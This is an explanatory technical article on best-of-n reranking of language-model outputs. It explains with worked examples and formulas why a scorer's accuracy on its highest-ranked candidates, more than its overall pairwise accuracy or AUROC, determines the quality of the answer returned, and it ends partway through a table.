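# Why best-of-n reranking depends on ranking the top candidates correctly

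## Best-of-n reranking and the scorers it relies on

Best-of-n reranking is a way to get better answers from a language model without further training. A program draws n answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and returns the answer with the highest score. Some early papers call this method rejection sampling, but other work uses that name for two related techniques. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses the name for fine-tuning a model on its own top-scored answers, while *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for drawing answers one at a time until one passes a score threshold.

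### The procedure

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool sweater.

The first step is sampling. A language model picks each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The program draws four of them, and these four form the candidate pool:

- Answer A: blot the stain, dab it with cold water and wool detergent, dry the sweater flat.
- Answer B: blot the stain and take the sweater to a dry cleaner. This is safe but less helpful.
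- Answer C: cover the stain in salt and run a hot wash, which shrinks the sweater.
- Answer D: apply chlorine bleach, which dissolves wool.

In the second step, a separate system called the scorer takes the prompt with each answer and outputs a number, say 0.81 for A, 0.64 for B, 0.52 for C and 0.20 for D. In the third step, the program returns only A to the user and discards the rest.

The program draws $y_1, \dots, y_n$ independently from the model for a prompt $x$ and returns the $y_i$ with the largest score $r(x, y_i)$, breaking ties at random. Only the order of the scores affects which answer it returns. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a scorer adding the same constant to every answer's correct score still picks the best answer, even though all its scores are wrong. No scorer can return a good answer that the model did not produce.

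Now suppose answer C had included a long, confident passage of chemistry, and the scorer had given it 0.88. The program would have returned C, and nothing in the procedure would have flagged the mistake.

### Origins and current use

The method took its current form in 2020 and 2021, largely at OpenAI. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers there sampled up to 512 summaries of a Reddit post, scored them with a model of human preferences and kept the top one. They treated this as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning, which is more resource-intensive because it trains the model itself until its answers score well.

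*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) then applied the idea to mathematics. It introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that many later experiments reuse. The system drew 100 solutions to each test problem and returned the one that a trained scorer ranked highest. The gain over ordinary fine-tuning was about as large as the gain from making the model 30 times bigger. Two months later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser to answer open-ended questions and selected the highest-scoring of 4, 16 or 64 answers. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the same model without selection 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning against the same scorer, people preferred its answers to the original model's only 58% of the time.

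Companies have since applied the method to harder tasks. In May 2025 Anthropic's *Claude 4* announcement included results for a "high compute" mode on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose from the rest. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. These gains combine the effects of the test filter and the scoring model. In December 2025 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, added a feature that compares several coding agents' work on the same task and recommends the best. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques.

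### Reward models, judges and verifiers

A scorer can be anything that assigns the number. Most are reward models, judges or verifiers.

A reward model is a neural network that learns from human choices. In the standard recipe, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in statistical terms, people look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then adjusts the scores so that they predict those picks according to the formula

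$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

When people compare two answers with equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. It predicts that they will choose the higher-scored answer about 73% of the time if it leads by one point, and about 88% of the time if it leads by two. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Nakano and colleagues trained their reward models on around 16,000 such human comparisons.

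A judge is a general-purpose language model with grading instructions in its prompt. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a Nemotron system for olympiad mathematics that uses judges to choose its final proof. The system revises proofs over several rounds of a long search and keeps up to three finalists. Three models, prompted to identify the milestones of a complete solution, then grade each finalist from 0 to 7, and the system submits the top-ranked proof. The system differs from plain best-of-n because it revises proofs first, but its last step is the same and depends on the judges in the same way.

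A verifier scores candidates specifically on correctness. It may be an ordinary program, such as a set of software tests or a script that compares a final number with an answer key, or a trained network like the one Cobbe and colleagues built, which outputs the probability that a solution is correct. They labeled their training solutions by the final answer alone, so the network also learned from solutions that were labeled correct but reached the right number through bad reasoning.

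The distinctions between these types are loose, and Dorner and colleagues use "verifier" for nearly any scorer. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) adds two more types: a majority vote among the candidates, and process reward models, which grade a solution step by step. It also questions the assumption behind all of them that one number can sum up a candidate. For example, an explanation of a chart may state one value correctly but compare two others wrongly, and it is not obvious what single score it should get.

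### Score and true quality

The score estimates an answer's true quality, which means correctness where a question has a right answer, and the preference of a careful, informed reader where it does not. Liu and colleagues write true quality as the score plus an error term. They stress that selection depends on the error in the top-scoring answer, not on the average size of the error.

Best-of-n reranking relies on a scorer because nobody knows the candidates' true quality when the choice is made. A benchmark comes with an answer key, but a user's own question does not, and someone who already had the key would have no reason to sample 64 answers. Software tests check only the behavior that their writer thought of, so insecure code can pass them. For open-ended questions, a person would have to read every candidate carefully before the user saw anything, and the judgment would still be uncertain.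 In the data behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, two labelers comparing the same pair of summaries agreed 72% of the time. Wahi calls true reward an idealization for this reason. Researchers approximate it with answer keys, independent tests or expert review, which they withhold from the scorer.

An experiment on GSM8K shows how much depends on the gap between the two. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports on a fixed set of 512 questions with 32 sampled answers each, and on what happens to best-of-32 as a perfect verifier gets worse:

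| What the verifier does | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Gives the right verdict every time | 77.2% |
| Flips 10% of its verdicts at random | 53.1% |
| Flips 30% | 28.7% |
| Flips 50% | 21.1% |
| Checks only the format of the answer | 21.3% |

The top figure is the ceiling, the share of questions for which at least one of the 32 answers was correct. The verifier in the 50% row does no better than picking an answer at random. A verifier that is right 90% of the time keeps only a little over half of the possible gain, because a typical pool contains about 25 wrong answers and the verifier passes two or three of them, which then tie with the right answers for first place. The format checker measures a real property of each answer, but that property is so weakly related to correctness that selecting on it doesn't improve the results.

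### How hard best-of-n optimizes the score

Best-of-n changes none of the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. It does change which answers reach the user, since high-scored answers turn up more often than the model alone would produce them. Researchers measure the size of this shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, they divide its probability under best-of-n by its probability under the unaided base model and take the logarithm. They then average over the answers that best-of-n returns. A result of zero means that selection changed nothing. For best-of-n the divergence obeys

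$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

where log is the natural logarithm. Wahi credits this bound to Beirami and colleagues; the OpenAI summarization team had already used the same expression in 2020 as an exact value. It is exact in the idealized case where no two candidates ever tie. In other cases the true divergence can be smaller. A model that gives the same answer every time leaves nothing to select, and its divergence is zero at any n.

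The log n term arises because best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was before, since the program can return an answer only if it is among the n draws. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is therefore at most log n, and so is its average. The subtracted term, which is always less than 1, is there because only answers at the very top of the score range become n times as likely.

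The bound makes n a usable measure of how hard the procedure optimizes the score, though the bound grows slowly. It is 1.2 for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512, so each eightfold increase in samples adds about 2. The reinforcement-learning runs listed in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* ranged from 1.8 to 19, and reaching 19 by selection alone would take nearly half a billion samples per prompt. Best-of-n is mild by comparison, but a modest n is still enough to find a flawed answer if the model produces it fairly often and the scorer overrates it.

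Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure of what people wanted once they optimize it. Two kinds of Goodhart effect matter for best-of-n. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on a noisy score also selects for the noise. In extremal Goodhart, the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds at extreme scores.

### Pairwise accuracy

Developers usually summarize a scorer's performance by its pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it ranks the better answer first. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, and people have already judged which is better. Random guessing gives 50%. The measure suits reward models because their training data already come in pairs.

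How often a reward model agrees with human preferences depends heavily on which pairs it is tested on. The larger reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* matched human preferences on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, almost the rate at which the labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). The same model reached 82.8% on pairs in which one summary was a labeler's slightly improved version of the other, and 97.2% on pairs in which one summary had the people's roles reversed.

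Pairwise accuracy has a second limitation, which matters more for best-of-n. It counts every pair equally, so two scorers with the same accuracy can give very different results. The four answers about the sweater make six pairs, and their true order is A, B, C, D. Suppose one scorer ranks them A, C, D, B, placing B below both C and D, and another ranks them C, A, B, D, placing C above both A and B. Each gets two pairs wrong, so each has a pairwise accuracy of 67%. Because best-of-n returns only the top-ranked answer, the user gets A, the best answer in the pool, with the first scorer, but gets C with the second and shrinks the sweater by following it.

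Liu and colleagues also conclude that, for reward models in general, accuracy on held-out pairs does not guarantee good results when the score is used for optimization. Results from a small pool also do not reliably show how well a scorer will perform with a larger one. On one GSM8K question, Dorner and colleagues found that different verifiers gave similar best-of-n accuracy when n was small but very different accuracy as n grew.

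## Why the highest-scored candidates decide the result

The two scorers in the sweater example had the same pairwise accuracy, but only one picked a good answer. In a larger pool, a scorer can pick the best candidate despite ranking most pairs wrong, or pick the worst despite ranking most pairs right.

### Two scorers and a pool of eight

Number eight candidates from 1, the best, to 8, the worst. They make 28 pairs.

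- Scorer A ranks them 1, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2. It puts the best candidate first and reverses the other seven.
- Scorer B ranks them 8, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. It keeps the true order, except that the worst candidate comes first.

Scorer A correctly orders only the seven pairs that include candidate 1, so its pairwise accuracy is 7 out of 28, or 25%. Scorer B misorders only the seven pairs that include candidate 8, so its accuracy is 21 out of 28, or 75%. Yet best-of-8 returns the best answer in the pool with scorer A and the worst with scorer B. A developer who compared the two on pairwise accuracy would reject scorer A because it does worse than random guessing.

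The same construction works for any n. A pool has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each candidate appears in n − 1 of them, or 2/n of the total. Scorer A therefore gets 2/n of the pairs right, and scorer B gets 1 − 2/n right. At n = 64, these are about 3% and 97%. Any scorer that returns the best candidate must get at least 2/n of the pairs right, and any scorer that returns the worst can get at most 1 − 2/n right. In a pool of eight, a scorer with any pairwise accuracy from 25% to 75% could therefore return either the best candidate or the worst.

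A perfect record does settle the matter. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. (The same is not true of reinforcement learning, where such a scorer can do worse than a less accurate one.)

Statisticians often report agreement between two rankings as Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows that, without ties, tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so the two measures carry the same information. Scorer A has a tau of −0.5 and scorer B has 0.5.

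Real rankings can behave like scorer B's. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, ranked about four million English Wikipedia pages by several measures of how central each page is in the network of links. Harmonic centrality and closeness had a tau of 0.92, the highest of any pair of measures he compared. Without ties, that would mean they ordered 96% of page pairs the same way. But their top-20 lists had no page in common. The top three pages by harmonic centrality were the United States, the United Kingdom and World War II, while closeness put a rural district in Iran first and a remix album a few places below.

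The cause was a flaw in how closeness treats a small group of pages. Closeness adds up the distances to a page from every page that can reach it, and a small total gives a high score. Few pages can reach a nearly isolated page, so its total is small and it scores very high. The two measures agreed almost exactly on 89% of the pages, but the remaining 11% were badly out of place. The page that closeness ranked as the most central on Wikipedia was actually one of the least central.

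*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures results by win rate, the chance that the returned answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the same model. If a scorer puts a fraction ε of random answer pairs in the wrong order, the true win rate can differ from the win rate implied by the scores by at most nε. This is because best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so it makes the scorer's mistakes at most n times as common.

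For a scorer that gets 1% of pairs wrong, the shortfall can be as large as 4 percentage points at n = 4 and 64 points at n = 64. Reward models usually make many more errors. The larger OpenAI reward model for summaries disagreed with people on about a third of news-summary pairs. At that rate, the limit passes 100 points by n = 3, so it no longer rules anything out.

Sriraman and Block prove that when n suits the scorer's error rate, no other method that only samples and scores answers can guarantee a much better win rate than best-of-n. Pairwise accuracy therefore gives a guarantee for small pools and accurate scorers, but that guarantee disappears as n grows.

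### Where the winner comes from

Most scorers are less extreme than A and B. To predict their results, it helps to know which part of the score range the winner is likely to come from.

A candidate's score quantile, u, is the fraction of the model's answers to the same prompt that score below it. An answer at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of what the model would produce. Let Q(u) be the mean true quality of answers at quantile u, and let V(n) be the mean true quality of the answer that best-of-n returns. Then

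$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n\, u^{n-1}\, du.$$

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, build their analysis on this identity, which Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, had already used. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Take any one candidate. Its quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because a quantile is just a position among the model's own answers.
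2. If its quantile is u, each of the other n − 1 candidates scores below it with probability u. All of them do so with probability $u^{n-1}$. This is the chance that the candidate wins.
3. Any of the n candidates could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density $n u^{n-1}$.
4. A winner at quantile u has mean true quality Q(u). Weighting Q(u) by the density and adding up over all quantiles gives V(n).

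The scorer affects the result only through Q, and the pool size only through the weight $n u^{n-1}$. At n = 16, the highest-scored answers have a weight of 16, so best-of-16 makes them 16 times as likely as the unaided model does. A median-scored answer has a weight of about 0.0005, which makes it about 2,000 times less likely.

The weight also determines what share of winners comes from each part of the score range:

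| n | Winner's average score quantile | From the lower half | From the top tenth | From the top hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 6.25% | 34% | 4% |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.0015% | 81.5% | 15% |
| 64 | 0.985 | practically none | 99.9% | 47% |

The winner comes from the lower half of the scorer's ranking only if all n candidates do, which has probability $0.5^n$. At n = 16 that happens about once in 65,000 pools, so randomly shuffling the lower half of the ranking would almost never change the selected answer. The average quantile in the second column is exactly n/(n + 1), as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) shows.

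The identity makes it possible to compare larger versions of scorers A and B. Measure true quality as the share of the model's answers that a given answer truly beats, so that it runs evenly from 0 to 1 and random selection averages 0.5. One scorer ranks the best tenth of answers correctly, above all others, and reverses the rest. It gets only 19% of pairs right. Another scorer ranks everything correctly except that it places the worst hundredth of answers on top, and it gets 98% of pairs right. The identity gives these values of V(n):

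| n | Perfect scorer | Best tenth correct, rest reversed | Worst hundredth on top, rest correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

At n = 4, the scorer with higher pairwise accuracy is the better choice. About two-thirds of winners still come from outside the top tenth, and the reversing scorer, with 19% accuracy, does worse than picking at random. At n = 16 the two scorers are nearly level. At n = 64 the reversing scorer is practically perfect, while the other, with 98% accuracy, barely beats random selection. The results change because the winners of larger pools come from a narrower band at the top, where the reversing scorer makes no mistakes and the other makes all of its serious ones.

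### Ranks, ties and other assumptions

Q is a function of quantiles, so the identity, like best-of-n itself, uses only the order of the scores. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) describes best-of-n as a reweighting of answers by rank rather than by raw score. Sriraman and Block object to judging a scorer by its average squared error because rescaling the scores changes that error but not the selected answers.

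The identity assumes that the program draws the candidates independently from one model with one prompt. This assumption fails if the model sees its earlier attempts before making a new one. It also fails if the pool mixes answers from several models, since one model's answers may then fill the top of the score range. The identity still holds for an average over many prompts, with the average of the prompts' Q curves replacing the single curve.

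It also assumes that no two candidates tie, but LLM judges often give tied scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score answers from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 different values. In 99% of pools of four, two or more candidates tied for the highest score, so the final choice among them was random.

When candidates tie, each member of the group is equally likely to win, so the calculation uses the group's average true quality. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* points out that ties can only lower the winner's expected quantile. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves* shows that as n grows, best-of-n approaches a random pick among all the answers that share the maximum score. If a judge gives a fifth of all answers the maximum score, sampling more cannot raise the expected quality above the average for that fifth.

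### What one more sample is worth

Suppose a program already has n candidates and draws one more. The newcomer changes the result only if it outscores the current leader, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1). When it does, the winning quantile jumps from the leader's position to the newcomer's, and true quality changes by however much Q rises or falls between them. Gui and colleagues write the average change as

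$$V(n+1) - V(n) = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\, dQ(u).$$

Here dQ(u) is the change in Q at quantile u, which is negative where Q falls. The factor $u^n(1-u)$ is the probability that the jump passes over u. This happens when all n existing candidates are below u, with probability $u^n$, and the new candidate is above it, with probability $1-u$.

Raising u makes it more likely that all the existing candidates are below u, but less likely that the new sample is above it. The product of these two probabilities is greatest at u = n/(n + 1), which is 0.94 at n = 16 and 0.985 at n = 64. At n = 16, a new sample has a 2.2% chance of moving the winner from below quantile 0.94 to above it, and less than a 0.001% chance of doing the same at the median. Whether the next sample helps therefore depends almost entirely on whether Q is rising or falling near the current winner.

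Even with a perfect scorer, each extra sample helps less than the one before. On the 0-to-1 quality scale used above, the fifth sample adds 0.033 on average and the 65th adds 0.0002. With an imperfect scorer, an extra sample can lower average quality. Gui and colleagues prove that the curve V(n) can have no more turning points than the curve Q(u).

- If Q never falls, so that higher-scored answers are at least as good on average all the way up, then a larger pool never hurts.
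- If Q rises and then falls, V(n) either has a single peak or moves in one direction throughout. A developer who can measure V(n) can safely stop at the first n where another sample no longer helps.

The single-peak rule needs care when applied to averages over many prompts. Q may peak at a low quantile for easy prompts and at a high one for hard prompts, and the average curve can then rise and fall more than once. In that case, Gui and colleagues recommend looking at groups of prompts separately.

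With the scorer that puts the worst hundredth of answers on top, results improve until n = 9, where V is 0.82, and then get worse. Each extra sample has a 1% chance of being one of the misplaced answers. If it is the first one in the pool, the scorer selects it and quality drops from about 0.9 to nearly 0. At n = 9, this risk lowers quality by about 0.008 per extra sample on average. The chance of finding a better ordinary answer raises quality by about the same amount, but that gain shrinks with every further draw.

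### How long a defect at the top stays hidden

A flaw that affects only a few very high scores does little harm in small pools, and small pools give little sign of it. Gui and colleagues make this precise. Take two scorers whose Q curves are the same except in the top fraction d of scores. Their results can differ by at most

$$(q_{\max} - q_{\min})\left(1 - (1-d)^n\right) \le (q_{\max} - q_{\min})\, n d,$$

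where $q_{\max} - q_{\min}$ is the range of true quality. The scorers can give different average results only when the winner comes from the top fraction d. All n candidates miss that region with probability $(1-d)^n$, so the winner comes from it with probability $1 - (1-d)^n$, and in the worst case every such win costs the full range of quality.

A defect in the top thousandth of scores can affect at most 1.6% of choices at n = 16, about 6% at n = 64, and 63% at n = 1,000. A defect in the top fraction d can affect very few choices while n is far below 1/d, and nearly all of them once n is several times 1/d. The first of the two limits is exact if the defect lowers Q by the same amount throughout the top fraction. The loss is then that amount multiplied by $1 - (1-d)^n$.

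A team that always uses four samples can therefore tolerate a scorer with rare, severe errors. But the team can learn almost nothing from a four-sample test about how the same scorer would perform with 1,000. On Dorner and colleagues' GSM8K question, several verifiers performed similarly at small n but differently at larger n, which fits this pattern.

Gui and colleagues also prove that a best-of-n curve measured up to some pool size cannot rule out a later decline, however steadily it rises. For any such curve, they construct another that matches it arbitrarily closely over the measured range and later falls back to the level of random selection. The proof shows only that a scorer could behave this way. Whether a real one does depends on how common its very large errors are. Still, the result is a good reason not to extrapolate from small pools to large ones.

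A pool of n = 1/d candidates can also be too large. In the example where the scorer ranks the worst hundredth of answers highest, 1/d is 100, but the best pool size is 9. At that size, the defect lowers average quality by about 0.08 compared with a perfect scorer. When misplaced answers are very bad and the remaining gains from sampling are small, a defect can cancel the benefit of further samples long before it dominates the results.

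### Near-ties at the top

Best-of-n can work well without choosing the best candidate. When it chooses another, the result is worse only by the difference in true quality between the two.

Researchers in ranking and selection, a branch of statistics about choosing among alternatives on noisy evidence, have separate measures for these goals. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, describe three:

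- The probability of correct selection is the chance of choosing the true best. For best-of-n this is top-1 accuracy.
- The probability of good selection is the chance of choosing an alternative that is close enough to the best, within some margin set in advance.
- The expected opportunity cost is the average gap in quality between the best alternative and the one chosen.

The opportunity cost comes closest to measuring what a user of best-of-n loses. In Landesberg's example, four candidates have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that gives all four the same score picks at random, so the chosen answer's quality averages about 0.74, which is 0.16 below the best. Almost all of that loss comes from failing to recognize the 0.90 answer, because confusing the other three with each other can lower quality by at most 0.02.

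If the pool is instead 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.30, a scorer that always puts the 0.88 answer first has a top-1 accuracy of zero, but its choice is only 0.02 worse than the best answer. The scorer succeeds in keeping the 0.30 answer out of first place. That success shows up in top-of-pool precision, which measures how good the top-scored candidates are, but not in top-1 accuracy.

Near-ties become more common as pools grow. If true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap between the best and second-best candidates is 1/(n + 1), or 0.2 at n = 4 and 0.015 at n = 64. *The (Surprising) Sample Optimality of Greedy Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking and Selection* (2023) makes the similar point that, in large sets of alternatives, picking the best may be prohibitively difficult, while picking a good one is usually easier. A scorer's top-1 accuracy can therefore fall as n grows while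 the answers it returns get better. In mathematics problems where an answer is either right or wrong, all the correct candidates tie for best, so the scorer only needs to pick one of them.

This argument relies on a meaningful scale of quality. When people have only said which of two answers they prefer, Sriraman and Block doubt that answers have a true numerical quality, and they use win rate instead. Win rate handles near-ties well, because two answers that beat almost the same share of the model's other answers have almost the same win rate. But it doesn't measure how bad a bad answer is. In the sweater example, choosing the dry cleaner over the home wash leaves the user with a cleaning bill, while choosing bleach ruins the sweater. If the model suggests bleach in only 1% of its answers, that answer's win rate is barely lower than that of the next-worst one. A developer who cares about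 rare, harmful answers needs a scale that gives those answers more weight.

### When weak candidates do not stay low

Although only the top of the ranking decides the result, a scorer must be accurate about bad answers as well as good ones, because it can mistakenly rank a bad answer first. Scorer B's only mistake, for example, concerned the worst candidate in the pool. An error is harmless if the candidates involved all score below the top, whatever their true quality, but an error about a weak candidate is as harmful as any other if it moves that candidate into first place.

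Larger pools are more likely to contain such errors. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 80% of the time, and the scorer rates one wrong answer in 200 above every correct one. These overrated answers make up only 0.4% of the model's answers. A pool of four contains at least one of them 1.6% of the time, a pool of 64 contains one 23% of the time, and a pool of 256 contains one 64% of the time. At n = 256, reranking therefore returns a wrong answer most of the time, even though the scorer overrates only 0.5% of wrong answers in this way.

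A score quantile compares an answer only with the model's other answers to the same prompt. If nearly all the answers to a hard prompt are poor, even the top of the pool will contain mostly poor answers, and the result will depend on whether the scorer ranks passable answers above bad ones. A scorer that distinguishes excellent answers from good ones but scores all others alike would be of little use on that prompt.

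The order of lower-ranked candidates can also matter when a system adds steps around the scorer. If a filter like Anthropic's test check for Claude 4 removes the candidate that the scorer would have ranked first, the second-ranked candidate becomes the answer, so swapping second and third place changes the result. In the Nemotron mathematics system, an error that drops the best proof from third place to fourth keeps it out of the final round of judging.

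## Right-or-wrong answers: from pairwise accuracy to the top of the ROC curve

In many mathematics and coding tasks, an answer is either correct or not. For such tasks, Dorner and colleagues prove that the accuracy of best-of-n on a given prompt depends only on the base accuracy p, which is the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, and the scorer's ROC curve, a standard plot of how well its scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. A judge and a trained verifier with the same curve therefore give the same accuracy at every n, even if they work very differently.

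### Building an ROC curve

Suppose a model has produced ten answers to a math problem, five correct and five wrong, and a scorer has scored them. Now set a threshold and accept every answer that scores at or above it. A very high threshold accepts nothing. Lowering it lets the answers in one at a time, starting from the top:

| Score of the next answer | Correct? | Share of wrong answers accepted so far | Share of correct answers accepted so far |
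|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | yes | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.84 | no | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.77 | yes | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.61 | yes | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.52 | no | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.33 | yes | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.15 | no | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The ROC curve plots the last column (vertical) against the one before it (horizontal). It starts in the lower-left corner with the highest-scored answers and ends in the upper-right corner with the lowest-scored ones, stepping up for each correct answer and right for each wrong one.

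ROC is short for receiver operating characteristic, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that the name comes from radar. A scorer that guesses at random produces a diagonal line, and a perfect scorer's curve runs up the left edge to the top-left corner and then across the top.

The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) counts ties as half. AUROC is therefore pairwise accuracy measured on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The ten answers in this example make 25 such pairs, and the scorer puts 18 of them in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.72.

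Another scorer might rank the same answers in this order: one wrong, three correct, one wrong, two correct, three wrong. It also gets 18 of the 25 pairs right, so its AUROC is 0.72 too. But its curve starts with a step to the right, because its top-ranked answer is wrong. If the model produced only these ten answers, a very large pool would almost certainly contain all of them. Best-of-n would then return a wrong answer with this scorer and a correct one with the first.

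The ROC curve must come from answers to a single prompt, since best-of-n never compares answers to different prompts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined a language model that scored attempts at the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. The model's AUROC was 0.79 when attempts at all the problems were pooled, but 0.75 within individual problems. The model tended to give higher scores to attempts at easier problems, which raises the pooled AUROC but doesn't help in choosing between attempts at the same problem.

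### The accuracy formula

Let F be the share of wrong answers that a threshold accepts, and T(F) the share of correct answers that it accepts. A random answer from the model falls below the threshold with probability

$$\psi(F) = (1-p)(1-F) + p\,(1-T(F)).$$

Dorner and colleagues prove that the accuracy of best-of-n, for n of 2 or more, is

$$A(n) = 1 - (1-p)\, n \int_0^1 \psi(F)^{n-1}\, dF.$$

The part after the minus sign is the probability that a wrong answer wins. It is the quantile identity applied to wrong answers, where ψ(F) is the score quantile of a wrong answer at the threshold and (1 − p)n is the average number of wrong answers in the pool.

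A perfect scorer provides a check. It accepts every correct answer before any wrong one, so T(F) = 1 throughout and ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F). The integral is then $(1-p)^{n-1}/n$, and the formula reduces to

$$A(n) = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

This is the chance that at least one of n answers is correct, which is the highest accuracy any scorer could achieve. With p = 0.3, it is 51% at n = 2, 76% at n = 4 and 99.7% at n = 16. For a scorer that guesses at random, T(F) = F, and the formula gives A(n) = p at every n.

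### With two candidates, AUROC decides

At n = 2, the pool can contain two correct answers, two wrong ones, or one of each. The scorer matters only in the mixed case, and there it picks the correct answer with probability equal to its AUROC. The accuracy is therefore

$$A(2) = p^2 + 2p(1-p) \times \text{AUROC}.$$

With p = 0.3, both answers are correct 9% of the time and the pool is mixed 42% of the time. A scorer with an AUROC of 0.8 picks the correct answer in 80% of the mixed pools, so the accuracy is 9% + 33.6% = 42.6%. That is 12.6 points better than a single sample, while a perfect scorer would gain 21 points. The scorer's recovery, its share of the possible gain, is therefore 60%. At n = 2, recovery is always 2 × AUROC − 1, whatever the base accuracy.

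For pools of two, pairwise accuracy over the whole range of scores is exactly the right measure. Misranking two mediocre answers matters as much as misranking two highly scored ones, because even a mediocre answer can easily be selected when there is only one other candidate.

With more candidates, a correct answer usually has to beat several wrong ones. Scherlis (2021), in *A generalization of ROC AUC for binary classifiers*, suggested measuring a scorer by comparing one example from one group with several from the other, and Dorner and colleagues built their proof on this idea. The chance that one correct answer outscores k wrong ones is

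$$k\int_0^1 T(F)\,(1-F)^{k-1}\,dF.$$

With one wrong answer (k = 1), every part of the curve has equal weight, and the result is the AUROC. As k grows, the weight moves toward the left edge. The leftmost tenth of the curve has 10% of the weight when k = 1, 65% when k = 10 and 99.5% when k = 50.

### In very large pools, only the slope at the origin counts

As n grows without limit, the winner comes from ever closer to the lower-left corner. If the curve starts at zero and is smooth there, Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy tends to

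$$\frac{sp}{sp + 1 - p},$$

where s is the slope of the curve at the origin. With p = 0.3, a slope of 0.5 gives about 18%, a slope of 5 gives 68% and a slope of 50 gives 96%. A slope of 1 gives 30%, the same as picking at random.

The slope is the ratio of correct to wrong answers among the very highest scores, divided by the same ratio among all answers. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) gives the general rule that the slope at any threshold equals the likelihood ratio there, which is how many times as likely a correct answer is as a wrong one to receive that score.

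For example, out of 1,000 answers with p = 0.3, 300 are correct and 700 are wrong. Suppose a very high threshold accepts 1% of the wrong answers, which is 7. If the slope is 5, it also accepts 5% of the correct ones, which is 15, so 68% of the 22 accepted answers are correct. With the same 7 wrong answers, it would accept 150 correct ones if the slope were 50, but only one or two if the slope were 0.5.

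Harder questions need a steeper slope because they have more wrong answers for each correct one. To reach 90% accuracy in the limit, the slope must be 21 when p = 0.3 but 171 when p = 0.05. *Mathematics of Data Science* warns that ROC curves can mislead when one group is much larger than the other, as wrong answers are on hard questions. A curve that looks excellent may then still leave mostly wrong answers at the top.

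If the curve instead starts above zero, as it did for the first scorer in the ten-answer example, some correct answers outscore every wrong one. A large enough pool will almost certainly include one of them, so accuracy tends to 100%. If some wrong answers outscore every correct one, the slope at the origin is zero and accuracy tends to 0%.

Ties for the highest score also limit accuracy. If a judge gives its maximum score to 60% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the ROC curve begins with a straight line of slope 3. With p = 0.3, accuracy then levels off at 56%.

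Three scorers with the same AUROC of 0.8 show what happens between n = 2 and the limit. All three work on a prompt with p = 0.3, and the formula gives these accuracies:

| n | Slope 0.5 at the origin | Slope 5 | Slope 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
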